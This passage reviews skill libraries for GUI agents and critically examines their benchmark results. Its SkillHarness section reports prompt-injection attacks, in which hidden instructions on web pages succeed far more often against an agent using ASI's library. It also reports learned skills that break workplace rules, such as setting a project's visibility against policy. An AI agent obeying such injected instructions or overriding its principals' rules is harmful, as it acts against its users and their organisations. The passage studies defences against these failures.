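PolySkill's structure seems more useful for keeping several websites' skills in one library. When one agent chose freely among the three shops for 150 iterations, it scored 43.1% on WebArena's shop, 66.7% on Amazon and 75.2% on Target. Three separate agents, each with 50 iterations on a single shop, did about as well on their own sites. SkillWeaver, with the same amount of practice and its best order of shops, scored 1.0 to 3.3 points lower than PolySkill on each.

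Keeping each shop's code separate also protects old skills. Yu and colleagues built skill libraries with ASI and PolySkill on WebArena's shop, updated them on Amazon and then Target, and retested them on the original tasks. ASI's score on those tasks dropped, while PolySkill's stayed about the same and ended 4.9 points above ASI's. PolySkill puts new code for Amazon in Amazon's class, so it should not interfere with the code for the first shop.

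A website can also become unfamiliar when its owners update it. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) found that ASI's success rate fell from 53.65% on the version where it had learned its skills to 41.84% on a changed version, and to 15.79% when pop-ups also blocked the page. The skills probably didn't cause most of that drop, because the agent called them only about once in ten tasks on the changed version, and even less often with the pop-ups.

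### SkillMigrator: looking for a similar page

Writing a forum post, opening an issue on GitLab and adding a product to an online shop are different tasks, but in each case the user fills in a few labelled boxes and clicks a button. SkillMigrator can use one skill for all three sites, which PolySkill would put in separate classes.

He and colleagues store each skill as a record with four parts:

- The intent is one sentence about what the skill does.
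- The operation template is a general pattern of actions, such as filling in several boxes and clicking a submit button. The researchers obtained these patterns by grouping training trajectories with similar sequences of actions. Other templates cover searching and clicking on a link with a certain text.
- The slots are the blanks to fill in. Each has a name such as `post_title`, a short description such as "the headline of the new entry", and a list of synonyms, including "subject", "summary" and "topic".
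- The page skeleton is a simplified accessibility tree of the page where the agent learned the skill. It keeps the role and name of each element.

The record contains no element numbers, so a page that numbers its elements differently cannot break it.

When a new task arrives, a planner splits it into subtasks. For each subtask, SkillMigrator gives every skill in the library a score:

score = 0.6 × text similarity + 0.4 × layout similarity

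To measure text similarity, a small language model turns two texts into lists of numbers and compares them. The first text combines the subtask with a one-line summary of the current page, and the second combines the skill's intent with the descriptions and synonyms of its slots.

Layout similarity compares the stored page skeleton with the accessibility tree of the current page. It depends on how many elements the program would have to add, remove or change to turn one tree into the other:

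layout similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (number of elements in the larger tree)

Suppose the stored tree has 10 elements, the current page has 12, and turning one into the other takes four changes. The layout similarity is 1 − 4/12 ≈ 0.67. If the text similarity is 0.35, the score is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.67 ≈ 0.48.

SkillMigrator uses the highest-scoring skill only if its score is at least 0.20. Otherwise, the model chooses a primitive action as usual. He et al. chose this threshold and the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 using a tenth of the training trajectories. The threshold is quite low. A skill can pass with a text similarity of one third and no layout similarity, or with a layout similarity of one half and no text similarity.

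### From a forum post to a product review

He et al. illustrate the method with a skill the agent learned on Postmill, a program for running online forums. The agent had created a post by entering a title and body and clicking a button. The new task is to write a review in an online shop, where the boxes are labelled "Summary" and "Review".

1. SkillMigrator scores its skills against the review page. The forum skill has the highest score, above the threshold, because both pages have labelled text boxes and a button in a similar arrangement.
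2. It matches the values in the task to the skill's slots. The planner has labelled the two texts `summary` and `comment`. "Summary" is on the list of synonyms for `post_title`, and "comment" is on the list for `post_body`, so the match is easy. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best overall pairing and makes sure that no two slots get the same value.
3. It then matches the slots to the boxes on the live page in the same way, by comparing descriptions and synonyms with each box's role and label. `post_title` goes to "Summary" and `post_body` to "Review".
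4. The template fills in both boxes and clicks the button whose label best fits a list of words such as "submit", "post", "save" and "publish".

Once the planner has set up the subtask, none of these steps needs the main model. If SkillMigrator cannot find a suitable box for a slot, it leaves that slot to the model.

The number of boxes the skill fills in also depends on the live page and the values the task supplies. If a form for creating a forum has five boxes but the task supplies only three values, the skill fills in three. On a GitLab issue page with a title and a description, it fills in two.

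The skill in this example could fail because many shops require a star rating with a review, and a forum post has no slot for one. At best, the shop would reject the form and the model would have to complete it. Worse, if the skill put text in the wrong box, it could publish the mistake, because the template ends by clicking the submit button. The similarity thresholds are the main protection against this.

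### Unseen domains on Mind2Web

Yu and colleagues let agents learn from 1,009 Mind2Web tasks and then tested them on three other sets: new tasks on the same websites, new websites of familiar types, and types of website (which the benchmark calls domains) that do not appear in the training tasks. The last set is the largest, with 912 tasks. A language model judges whether the agent completed each task, so the scores are not comparable with AWM's much lower whole-task scores on Mind2Web, which measured agreement with recorded human actions.

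He and colleagues used the same setup for SkillMigrator. These are the results for the unseen domains with GPT-4.1:

| System | Tasks solved | Actions per solved task | Skills in library | Reuse rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No library | 62.3% | 8.0 | – | – |
| ASI, static | 57.3% | 7.6 | 33 | 17.4% |
| PolySkill, static | 60.1% | 7.2 | 36 | 22.7% |
| SkillMigrator, static | 59.4% | 6.6 | 31 | 28.1% |
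| ASI, updating | 62.1% | 7.4 | 66 | 23.6% |
| PolySkill, updating | 63.4% | 6.9 | 56 | 31.0% |
| SkillMigrator, updating | 63.0% | 6.2 | 49 | 35.4% |

The agent without a library solved more tasks than any agent with a static library. ASI's library lowered the success rate by 5.0 percentage points, SkillMigrator's by 2.9 and PolySkill's by 2.2. With online updating, PolySkill's library raised the success rate by 1.1 points and SkillMigrator's by 0.7, while ASI's left it almost unchanged.

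Only the experiments with static libraries test skills in entirely unfamiliar software. Some of the improvement from updating the libraries probably comes from practice on the test websites, though the agents may also have learned things that helped on other sites.

The agent without a library may have scored lower than the 62.3% that Yu and colleagues list, because the gains and losses they print next to the other scores are correct only if it scored 60.2%. If it did, PolySkill's static library made practically no difference, and its updating library raised the score by 3.2 points. With either baseline, the static library did not make GPT-4.1 more reliable in unseen domains.

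The same happened with other models. The next table shows the change in success rate with PolySkill compared with no library, in percentage points, first with a static library and then with updating.

| Model | New tasks, familiar sites | New sites, familiar domains | New domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.6 / +9.4 | +1.4 / +5.1 | −2.2 / +1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +2.2 / +5.5 | +0.5 / +1.8 | +0.2 / +2.1 |
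| Qwen3-Coder | +1.5 / +6.7 | −0.9 / +3.7 | −1.6 / +2.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | +1.3 / +4.4 | +0.5 / +2.9 | −0.8 / +2.3 |

A static library helped a little on familiar websites, made almost no difference on new sites in familiar domains, and slightly lowered scores in new domains for three of the four models. Updating the library helped in all twelve cases, but by far the most on familiar websites. In new domains the gains were small, and the standard errors that Yu and colleagues report for those scores, over three runs, range from 1.8 points with Claude to 4.8 with GLM-4.5. No single gain there is convincing, but all of them are positive, so updating probably helps a little.

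### How far to trust differences of one or two points

The automatic judge adds more uncertainty. Yu and colleagues use GPT-4.1 with instructions from WebJudge, an evaluation method that lists a task's key requirements, picks out the screenshots that seem most relevant, and uses these and the agent's actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that WebJudge's verdicts matched those of human judges about 85% of the time.

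If the judge is equally accurate here, about 137 of the 912 verdicts on each system would be wrong. PolySkill's updating library solved only about ten more tasks than the agent without a library. Many of the errors should cancel out, since the judge can be wrong in either direction and makes some of the same mistakes for every system. When Xue and colleagues compared overall success rates, the judge's differed from the human ones by only 3.8 points on average. But that is still larger than every difference in the GPT-4.1 table between an agent with a library and the one without, except the 5.0 points that ASI's static library lost.

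The tasks may also be out of date. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web and found that 47% were either invalid or had outdated human demonstrations. Impossible tasks would lower every system's score and make real differences between systems harder to see.

The success rates that He and colleagues list for ASI and PolySkill exactly match those in the PolySkill paper. They probably copied these figures, so they may have tested SkillMigrator at a different time and under slightly different conditions. The 0.4-point difference between the two updating libraries therefore doesn't show which is better.

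The savings in actions are more consistent. All six libraries reduced actions per solved task, and SkillMigrator reduced them the most, from 8.0 to 6.6 with a static library and to 6.2 with updating. However, He and colleagues count only the primitive actions that the model chooses, so a skill counts as zero no matter how many clicks it performs. They also count only successful attempts, so each average covers a different set of tasks.

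PolySkill and SkillMigrator have higher reuse rates than ASI mainly because their libraries are smaller. If He and colleagues define reuse as Yu and colleagues do, agents used about 17 of the 56 skills in PolySkill's updating library at least once (31.0%), about 17 of 49 in SkillMigrator's (35.4%), and about 16 of 66 in ASI's (23.6%).

### Fewer actions but fewer solved tasks on WebArena

On WebArena, programs check the results, so the scores don't depend on a language model's judgment. ASI and PolySkill learn on WebArena's websites as they work through the tasks. The table shows results with GPT-4.1, including combinations in which SkillMigrator uses another library when none of its own skills passes the threshold.

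| System | Tasks solved | Actions per solved task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No library | 38.5% | 6.5 |
| SkillWeaver | 43.6% | 6.1 |
| ASI | 46.5% | 6.2 |
| PolySkill | 49.3% | 5.9 |
| SkillMigrator | 45.7% | 5.4 |
| SkillMigrator, then ASI | 47.2% | 5.3 |
| SkillMigrator, then PolySkill | 47.7% | 5.3 |

SkillMigrator needed about 8% fewer actions than PolySkill but solved 3.6 percentage points fewer tasks, or about 29 of the 812. He et al. describe the savings as coming "at matched task success rate", which is generous given this gap. Most of the gap comes from GitLab, where SkillMigrator solved 46.7% of tasks and PolySkill 54.2%, and the shop, where the rates were 45.5% and 51.4%. PolySkill writes code for each of these sites, which can include steps that only that site needs. SkillMigrator's templates are general enough to use on many sites but can't include such steps, which may be why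 it solved fewer tasks.

Adding SkillMigrator to PolySkill lowered the success rate by 1.6 percentage points but saved 0.6 actions per solved task. Adding SkillMigrator to ASI slightly improved both measures.

PolySkill's lead over ASI is uncertain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yu and colleagues report averages of 59.5% for PolySkill and 55.8% for ASI, a lead of 3.7 points. Weighting each website's score by its number of tasks reproduces their averages for GPT-4.1, but with Claude it gives 57.2% and 56.6%, a lead of 0.6 points.

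### Does the layout matter?

He and colleagues removed parts of SkillMigrator one at a time to see which ones mattered.

| Version of SkillMigrator | WebArena: solved | WebArena: actions | Unseen domains: solved | Unseen domains: actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 45.7% | 5.4 | 59.4% | 6.6 |
| Without layout matching | 39.2% | 5.7 | 55.8% | 7.3 |
| Without synonyms | 45.4% | 5.4 | 57.0% | 7.1 |
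| Without the threshold | 45.3% | 4.7 | 57.8% | 6.3 |

Without layout matching, SkillMigrator solved 39.2% of the WebArena tasks, almost the same as the agent with no library (38.5%). In the unseen domains, it scored 6.5 points lower than that agent. Choosing skills by text alone evidently led the agent to use the wrong ones. He and colleagues explain that tasks with similar wording can require different steps, which the agent can't tell from the text.

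They also varied the balance between text and layout on WebArena. The success rate stayed within 0.6 points of the standard version for text weights from zero to 0.6, so layout matching alone worked about as well as the combination, at least on those websites.

Synonyms made little difference on WebArena but added 2.4 points in the unseen domains, where websites are more likely to use labels the agent has not seen. Removing the threshold saved actions on WebArena and had little effect on success. In the unseen domains, removing it lowered success by 1.6 points, which fits the idea that a poorly matched skill does more harm in unfamiliar software.

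Layout matching prevented much of the damage that badly chosen skills would have done in the unseen domains, but the complete static version still solved fewer tasks there than the agent with only primitive actions.

*SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, also matches descriptions of elements to the live page while a skill is running. On three Online-Mind2Web domains held out of training, it solved 43.5% of the tasks, compared with 26.3% for its strongest competitor. The comparison did not include PolySkill or SkillMigrator. SCAFFOLD also trains the underlying model on its successful attempts, so the skills may account for only part of the gain.

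SkillMigrator assumes that pages with a similar structure behave similarly. He and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when two pages look alike but lead to different results, and they suggest that screenshots could help tell them apart. The templates cover only the kinds of action that appeared in training, so the agent has to use primitive actions for others, such as dragging and dropping or handling dialog boxes.

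## AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-E and WebXSkill: checking that a stored skill fits the screen

SkillMigrator checks its score against the current page only before a skill's first click. The remaining actions run without the model looking at the screen again, so if a pop-up opens halfway, every action after it can go wrong.

An agent can reduce this risk by checking the screen before a skill runs, checking the result afterwards, or reading the skill as instructions and performing the steps itself. Two phone agents from 2025 show that even checking the screen beforehand can be hard.

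### AppAgentX: shortcuts from a record of past screens

*AppAgentX* (Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that operates Android phones from screenshots alone. A program marks the buttons, icons and text boxes in each screenshot, and GPT-4o chooses among five basic actions: tapping, long-pressing, swiping, typing and going back.

The agent keeps a record of the screens it has visited, the elements it used on them and the screen each action led to. GPT-4o adds a description of what each screen and element is for. The agent then turns routines into shortcuts:

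1. GPT-4o judges whether a task contains a routine that needs little thought, such as tapping a search box, typing and tapping the search button.
2. If it does, the model reads the recorded trajectory and writes a shortcut, with a description of when it applies and an ordered list of the basic actions it replaces.
3. On later screens, the agent compares pictures of the visible elements with the stored ones. If a matching element belongs to a shortcut, the model reads the description and decides whether the shortcut suits the current task.
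4. If so, the model fills in details such as the search text, and the program performs the actions. Otherwise, or if the shortcut fails, the agent goes back to basic actions.

The model uses general knowledge to judge which routines are likely to recur, without counting how often a sequence occurs, so a single task can produce a shortcut. The fallback in step 4 depends on the agent noticing that a shortcut has gone wrong, but Jiang and colleagues don't explain how it does this.

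They tested the agent on 50 tasks in nine apps, and by default ran each task five times:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Seconds per step | Tokens per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AppAgent (an earlier agent) | 69.7% | 9.3 | 24 | 8,460 |
| AppAgentX, basic actions only | 70.8% | 9.1 | 23 | 9,260 |
| AppAgentX with shortcuts | 71.4% | 5.7 | 16 | 4,940 |

Shortcuts cut the average time per task from 209 to 91 seconds but raised the success rate by only 0.6 percentage points, which is one or two attempts in 250. The time saved grew with the length of the task, from 12 seconds on tasks of up to five steps to 75 seconds on tasks of more than ten.

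AppAgentX solved far more tasks than AppAgent on three larger benchmarks: 88.2% against 46.3% in DroidTask, 62.5% against 41.7% in AndroidWorld, and 39.3% against 10.3% in A3. It also took 47% to 64% less time. But Jiang and colleagues did not run AppAgentX without shortcuts on these benchmarks, so the results don't isolate the effect of shortcuts. Shortcuts made almost no difference to success in the smaller test, so they probably don't explain gains of 21 to 42 percentage points. The scores also don't separate apps in the agent's history from apps it had never used.

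### Mobile-Agent-E: shortcuts with preconditions

*Mobile-Agent-E* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attaches an explicit precondition to every shortcut. Its agent divides the work among several roles, most of them separate calls to the same model. A Manager plans, an Operator chooses each action, and an Action Reflector compares the screens before and after it. After a task, the model also writes new shortcuts and "tips", which are general lessons in plain text.

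The agent started with one shortcut that the researchers supplied. It taps a text box, types and presses Enter, and its precondition is an empty text box on the screen. After 25 tasks, the agent had written six more, including this one, shown here in shortened form:

```
Switch_App_And_Search(app_name, x, y, text)
precondition: the app is open in the background, and its
              search bar will be visible after the switch
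actions:      Switch_App, Tap(x, y), Type(text), Enter
```

`Switch_App` only brings up the list of open apps. The shortcut never taps the target app, and none of its actions uses `app_name`. The precondition is also flawed, because half of it describes a screen that the Operator can't see until the shortcut is already running.

Another learned shortcut, `Create_New_Note`, always taps the point (929, 2053). Its precondition requires the button for adding a note to be visible but doesn't specify where. On a phone with a different screen size, the precondition could be met and the tap could still miss the button.

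The Operator also has to check the precondition itself, and it sometimes gets this wrong. In one test, the agent had searched Walmart's app for ribeye steak and next had to search for oranges. It called the supplied search shortcut while the old text was still in the search box. The Action Reflector reported an error, and the Operator's second attempt also failed. After two failures in a row, the system passes the problem to the Manager, which in this case told the Operator to tap the "x" that clears the box. In another test, the agent called a search shortcut while the phone was still showing the list of open apps. Wang and colleagues suggest that a separate agent for checking preconditions could prevent such mistakes.

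The Action Reflector judges a shortcut as a single action, so it checks the result only after the whole sequence has run. It can report to the agent that the search went wrong, but it can't stop the typing halfway.

### Tips did more than shortcuts

Wang and colleagues wrote 25 long tasks, such as comparing the price of an air fryer at Walmart and Amazon. Most involve more than one app. For each task, people checked what share of the listed requirements the agent met. With GPT-4o, this satisfaction score was 53.0% for the best earlier agent and 75.1% for Mobile-Agent-E without learning, so the division into roles accounts for a large part of the improvement.

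| Model | Satisfaction score: without → with learning | Share of actions that were shortcuts | Seconds per operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% → 86.9% | 12.4% → 14.4% | 30.1 → 27.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.5% → 83.0% | 12.8% → 13.2% | 41.0 → 39.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.9% → 71.2% | 11.9% → 14.8% | 30.8 → 27.2 |

Most of the gain in satisfaction seems to come from the tips. The agent without learning already had the supplied shortcut, and learning raised the share of shortcuts by at most three points. Wang and colleagues found that in attempts that used no newly learned shortcut, the learning agent still scored 87.5% with GPT-4o, against 79.7% without learning. With Claude, the scores were 85.2% and 75.6%. ASI's experiment on the shopping site is consistent with this, since tested skills did almost as well when the model read them as text.

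The agent got these results on familiar software, working through five related tasks in a row with a shared memory. When it wrote new shortcuts and tips, it could read the tasks still to come, so it could prepare for tasks that a real user would not have announced. The only trial outside this set-up was one new task, which the agent completed using shortcuts and tips from all 25 earlier tasks.

### WebXSkill: one skill, two ways to use it

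*WebXSkill* (2026) stores each skill as a sequence of actions with a sentence of guidance for every action. The system can run the actions or show the agent the guidance. A search skill for WebArena's shop looks like this in shortened form:

```
search_products_from_homepage(query)
1. Focus the search box.                   click the box "search"
2. Type the query, clearing any old text.  type {query}
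3. Submit the search.                      click the button "Search"
```

Step 2 avoids the problem that Mobile-Agent-E had with the oranges.

WebXSkill mines its skills from publicly available trajectories, excluding any from the benchmarks. For WebArena, the trajectories come from another agent's attempts at 2,500 tasks that it had made up. These were not the test tasks, but they took place on the same websites. A language model looks for reusable runs of three to six actions, even in failed attempts, and the system discards any skill that does not run in a test. To check for leaks, the developers removed 196 tasks that closely resembled test tasks and rebuilt the library. GPT-5's success rate fell only from 69.5% to 68.8%, a difference of one task out of 154.

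The library holds 591 skills, indexed by web address. A skill filed under `gitlab/*/*/-/issues/*` belongs to the issue pages of every GitLab project, because each asterisk can stand for any name. When the agent opens a page, the system offers it up to 20 skills with a matching address and drops those whose buttons or boxes are missing from the page. This check works like a precondition that ordinary code can test. When the agent instead searched all the skills as one list, GPT-5 solved 59.1% of the tasks, about the same as with no skills (59.7%).

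The agent can then use the skill in one of two modes:

- In automatic mode (the developers call it "grounded"), the skill is a function. The agent calls it once, and the program finds each element on the live page and performs the actions. The agent's instructions are to switch to ordinary actions if the call fails instead of repeating it.
- In instruction mode ("guided"), the agent asks for a skill, receives the steps and carries them out with ordinary clicks and typing. It sees the page again after each step.

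In one task, the agent had to change the delivery address on an order and used a skill in instruction mode. The skill covered the street, city and postcode, but not the drop-down menu for the state. After saving the form, the agent noticed that the state was still wrong, reopened the form and chose New York.

### Which mode suits which model

The developers compared the two modes on WebArena and on 11 live websites from WebVoyager, a benchmark of everyday web tasks. They tested the version without skills only with GPT-5 and the largest Qwen model.

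| Model | Benchmark | No skills | Automatic | Instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | WebArena | 59.7% | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | WebVoyager | 71.9% | 86.1% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | WebArena | – | 59.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | WebVoyager | – | 90.0% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | WebArena | 45.5% | 48.7% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | WebArena | – | 44.2% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | WebVoyager | – | 71.9% | 84.9% |

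GPT-5 and the newer Qwen3.6 did better in automatic mode, and both Qwen3.5 models did better with instructions. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 did better in automatic mode and the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 didn't. The developers read the larger Qwen3.5 model's attempts and found that it was worse at recovering when a skill failed. On WebArena, the two modes are only one task apart with GPT-5 and two with Qwen3.6, so the WebVoyager results are better evidence that the stronger models do better in automatic mode.

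The models did not make this choice well on their own. When offered both modes, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-122B chose automatic execution about 97% of the time, and Qwen's success rate fell to 42.2%, lower than without any skills.

Recovery matters because WebXSkill's stored skills work only 77% of the time. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, a skill that replaces four decisions, each 95% reliable, would have to work 86% of the time to break even. GPT-5 still gained almost ten points, presumably because it detected many of the failures and continued with primitive actions. Some failures were also harmless. On the shop's administration site, where only 52% of calls ran without an error, many skills ended with a stray click meant to close a menu, and 80% of the affected tasks still succeeded.

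The guidance seems to help even when the program performs the actions. Without the sentence for each step, GPT-5's score in automatic mode dropped from 69.5% to 60.4%, hardly better than its score with no skills.

The savings in steps were small. GPT-5 averaged 10.4 steps per WebArena task without skills, 9.3 in automatic mode and 10.5 with instructions.

### Instructions from other websites

The developers also tested GPT-5 on the live websites in WebVoyager, giving it only the skills from WebArena, in instruction mode. The agent solved 85.1% of the tasks, compared with 71.9% without skills, which is a better result than most for a test in unfamiliar software. The percentages are consistent with 469 tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain.

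It is less clear that the skills' content caused the improvement. WebArena's skills did slightly better than skills from the live sites (82.7% in the same mode). The largest gain was on the sports site ESPN, where the score rose from 59.1% to 93.2%, although WebArena has no sports site. Some of the benefit may therefore come from general advice about using websites, as it may have with AWM's randomly chosen workflows. A control test with irrelevant skills would help settle this.

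On the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web, the measured gain depends on which model judges the attempts. With skills from WebArena, GPT-5's score rose by 8.3 points with GPT-4.1 as judge, 12.7 with GPT-5.1 and 6.7 with a version of WebJudge. A simpler agent that had no skills but could issue up to three actions at once matched the agent with WebArena skills when WebJudge was the judge, and scored 7 to 9 points lower with the other two.

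### SCAFFOLD: checking before and after

SCAFFOLD, which He and colleagues developed independently of SkillMigrator, gives each skill a precondition and also a postcondition, which must be true after the skill has run. A simple skill looks roughly like this:

```python
def type_in_field(label, value):
    # precondition: the page has an input box with this label
    box = find_input(label)
    click(box)
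    type_text(value)
    # postcondition: the box contains the value
```

A small, cheap model that can read screenshots answers yes or no for each condition:

1. If the precondition fails, for example because a pop-up covers the box, the skill doesn't run, and the agent uses primitive actions or another skill.
2. If the postcondition fails, the system refreshes its view of the page and tries once more.
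3. If that also fails, the agent takes over again, with a note about the failure.
4. If a skill succeeds in fewer than 60% of its last 20 calls, the system takes it out of the library and tries to learn it again from new trajectories.

Skills can call other skills. On the shopping site, `search_and_filter` uses basic skills for clicking and typing. `checkout_cheapest_in_category` calls `search_and_filter`, and `restock_pantry(items, budget)` calls the checkout skill once for each item. Nesting makes checks more important because failures compound. If a skill calls three others that each work 90% of the time, it works only 73% of the time. If a check caught every failure and a second try was as likely to succeed as the first, the rate would rise to 97%.

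He and colleagues tested whether nesting helps by forbidding skills to call each other. With a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the success rate fell from 42.7% to 36.4% on WebArena and from 43.5% to 36.1% on website types not seen in training. They credit the conditions with some of SCAFFOLD's robustness but did not test a version without them.

Two other experiments give a rough idea of what the conditions contribute. He et al. scrambled the hidden labels in the code of each WebArena page without changing the visible page. SCAFFOLD normally finds elements by description, and its score fell only from 42.7% to 40.6%. The score of a version that stored fixed references to elements fell from 41.2% to 33.5%. That version probably kept its preconditions and postconditions, in which case they did not make up for the outdated references. In a separate run, adding a skill for closing pop-ups reduced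 failures due to pop-ups from 6.1% to 2.3% of attempts. Checking a precondition can reveal that something is blocking the page, but the agent still needs a way to remove it.

Bai and colleagues describe the overhead of such checks as an open problem for GUI agents. The overhead is small in SCAFFOLD, where a successful task uses 79,000 tokens and roughly 5% of them go to checking (4.6 calls of about 800 tokens each). SkillWeaver used 118,000 tokens with the same small model.

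More recent systems go further in both checking and recovery. *TutorialGUI* (2026) has an independent verifier compare the screens before and after a skill runs and mark each postcondition as pass, fail or inconclusive. The verifier is instructed to ignore the agent's claims of success. *PrecogUI* (2026) prescribes a response to each common problem. The agent closes a pop-up, waits briefly at a blank screen, retries once if nothing happens, and abandons a path that leads away from the goal. It must then check the screen again before continuing.

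### SkillHarness: checking that a skill is allowed

A skill can fit the screen and still do something the user or their employer wouldn't want. For example, a single call to `restock_pantry` could buy a whole list of products. *SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds limits on when the agent may use a skill. Chen, Yi and colleagues argue that earlier systems learn only from successful attempts, and that an attempt can succeed while breaking a rule.

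One of their test tasks is to create a private GitLab project called "planner" and add two members. The organisation's policy, which outranks the user's request, requires every new project to have "Internal" visibility. If ASI's judge considered only the request, ASI would treat a run that created the private project as a success, and it could then store a function that breaks the policy every time it runs.

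SkillHarness separates the strategy from the clicks. A "macro skill" describes a general goal in text and links to "micro skills", which contain short pieces of code with blanks to fill in. Each macro skill also has three kinds of information about its limits:

- ways of reaching the goal that have worked, each with a visible sign that it is complete
- lessons from failed attempts
- risk guards, which are conditions that must hold before a linked micro skill may run, such as that the user has agreed to a data submission

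The agent collects these while it practises on tasks, which it can propose itself. When a real task arrives, the planner checks the guards against the screen. If a condition doesn't hold, the planner leaves out the micro skill, and the model chooses the next action instead. The system also stops using a piece of code after the code fails several times in a row for the same purpose.

On a benchmark of workplace rules, Chen and colleagues found that one of SkillHarness's 46 learned skills broke a rule (2.2%), compared with 17 of SkillWeaver's 39 (43.6%) and 12 of ASI's 16 (75%). The gap is wide, though the libraries are small and a single violation makes a skill count as unsafe.

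The next table shows how the agents then performed with GPT-5.4-mini. The third column is the share of workplace tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule. The last column shows how often attacks worked on a different benchmark, in which web pages contain hidden instructions from an attacker. The libraries learned from set tasks were static.

| How the agent practised | Skill library | Completed within the rules | Attacks that worked |
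| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set tasks | None | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| Set tasks | ASI | 20.5% | 77.5% |
| Set tasks | SkillHarness | 30.4% | 2.5% |
| Its own tasks | None | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| Its own tasks | SkillWeaver | 8.2% | 9.5% |
| Its own tasks | SkillHarness | 26.4% | 1.2% |

ASI's library made the agent nearly four times as vulnerable to attacks. ASI probably stored steps from practice runs in which the agent had followed an attacker's instructions as well as the user's. SkillHarness improved both measures, but its planner also looks for risks at every step, so the library may not account for all of the improvement.

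Chen and colleagues removed parts of SkillHarness to see which ones mattered. Without the limits, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time instead of 1.2%, while the share of tasks solved fell only from 79.8% to 76.2%. Removing the micro skills changed neither rate, so in this test the gains in safety and reliability came from the text about when and how to act, not from the stored code.

They also added pop-ups and misleading labels to the apps in another benchmark, and measured how often the skills the agent called worked as intended. SkillHarness and SkillWeaver did about equally well in the unaltered apps, and SkillHarness did much better in the altered ones. But its micro skills are small pieces of a task, and its planner holds back those that don't seem to fit, so the skills it calls are more likely to succeed.

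How well the guards work depends on the model that reads them. When Chen and colleagues gave the library to other models, no attacks succeeded against Qwen3.6-plus, but 31.8% succeeded against MAI-UI-8B, a small model that is poor at following instructions. The guards also cover only the kinds of risk that the agent met during practice, so new kinds of attack can get past them, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

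## A skill library that revises itself in four desktop programs

SCAFFOLD and SkillHarness stop using a skill that keeps failing, but a system could instead rewrite it. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (Hu, Liang and Zhu, 2026) describes a system that can rewrite its skills after every round of practice. Hu, Liang and Zhu had an agent repeat the same OSWorld tasks 20 to 40 times, and for comparison ran the same agent with a skill library that stayed empty.

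### One round of practice

The tasks come from the image editor GIMP, the video player VLC, the word processor LibreOffice Writer and the email program Thunderbird. Each program has its own skill library, and a round is one attempt at each of the program's tasks.

The models stay the same throughout. EvoCUA-32B, an open model for computer use, looks at the screenshot and chooses the next action. If the action needs a position on the screen, the model describes the target in words, such as "the Layer menu", and a grounding method called MVP turns the description into coordinates. A third model, Kimi K2.5, maintains the library between rounds:

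1. It condenses each trajectory into a list of facts about what the agent did and how the screen changed. The list includes the official OSWorld score.
2. For each task, it reads the facts from up to five rounds and decides whether to create, edit or delete a skill, or to change nothing. It can create a skill only after five attempts at a task, so the library is empty for the first five rounds.
3. Ordinary code checks the decision and turns down, for example, a new skill whose name already exists.
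4. Kimi K2.5 writes the skill as a text document. For an edit, it writes the whole document again, and the system keeps the old version.
5. The agent gets the revised library at the start of the next round.

During a task, the agent sees only the skills' names and descriptions and requests the full text of any that look relevant. It still performs every click and keystroke itself.

The official score is more reliable than the language-model judges in AWM and ASI, but users' own tasks don't have one, so the system would have to learn from weaker feedback in everyday use.

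Unlike ASI, the system stores a new skill without testing it first. The next round shows whether the agent does better, but if it does worse, the system cannot automatically return to an older version.

### Scores before and after the library opened

The agent with skills scored higher in all four programs. The table gives average scores from the sixth round onwards, when the library was available. It also gives the difference between the two agents in the first five rounds, when both libraries were empty. Scores are percentages and can include partial credit, and differences are in percentage points.

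| Program (tasks, rounds) | With skills | Empty library | Later difference | Difference while both were empty | Later minus early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GIMP (26, 35) | 80.2 | 74.4 | +5.7 | −4.0 | +9.7 |
| VLC (17, 20) | 64.0 | 45.4 | +18.6 | +4.7 | +13.9 |
| Writer (23, 20) | 63.9 | 52.0 | +11.8 | +9.1 | +2.7 |
| Thunderbird (15, 40) | 74.7 | 62.3 | +12.4 | −6.7 | +19.1 |

The later difference is about three more tasks per round in VLC and one or two more in GIMP. The gap was fairly steady from round to round in VLC, but the two GIMP curves crossed repeatedly.

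In the first five rounds, the two agents had the same models, instructions and tasks, and neither had any skills, so skills can't explain the early differences. *EvoCUA* (2026) describes one likely cause. Delays and small changes in how the screen is drawn can make identical actions lead to different results, so scores vary even when the model always picks its most probable answer. This variation can change scores a lot when there are few tasks. Thunderbird's −6.7 points correspond to five attempts out of 75.

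In Writer, the agent that later got skills was already 9.1 points ahead before it had any. Subtracting that lead from the later gap leaves 2.7 points, or less than one task per round. Hu and colleagues also caution that most of the gap in Writer cannot be credited to the skills.

Subtracting the early lead is right only if it had a lasting cause, such as a difference between the machines used for the two runs. If the lead was luck, it would probably have faded anyway, and the full 11.8 points would be the better estimate. One run per condition isn't enough to tell which is true, so the skills may have added anywhere from about 3 to 12 points in Writer. The estimates for VLC and Thunderbird stay above 12 either way.

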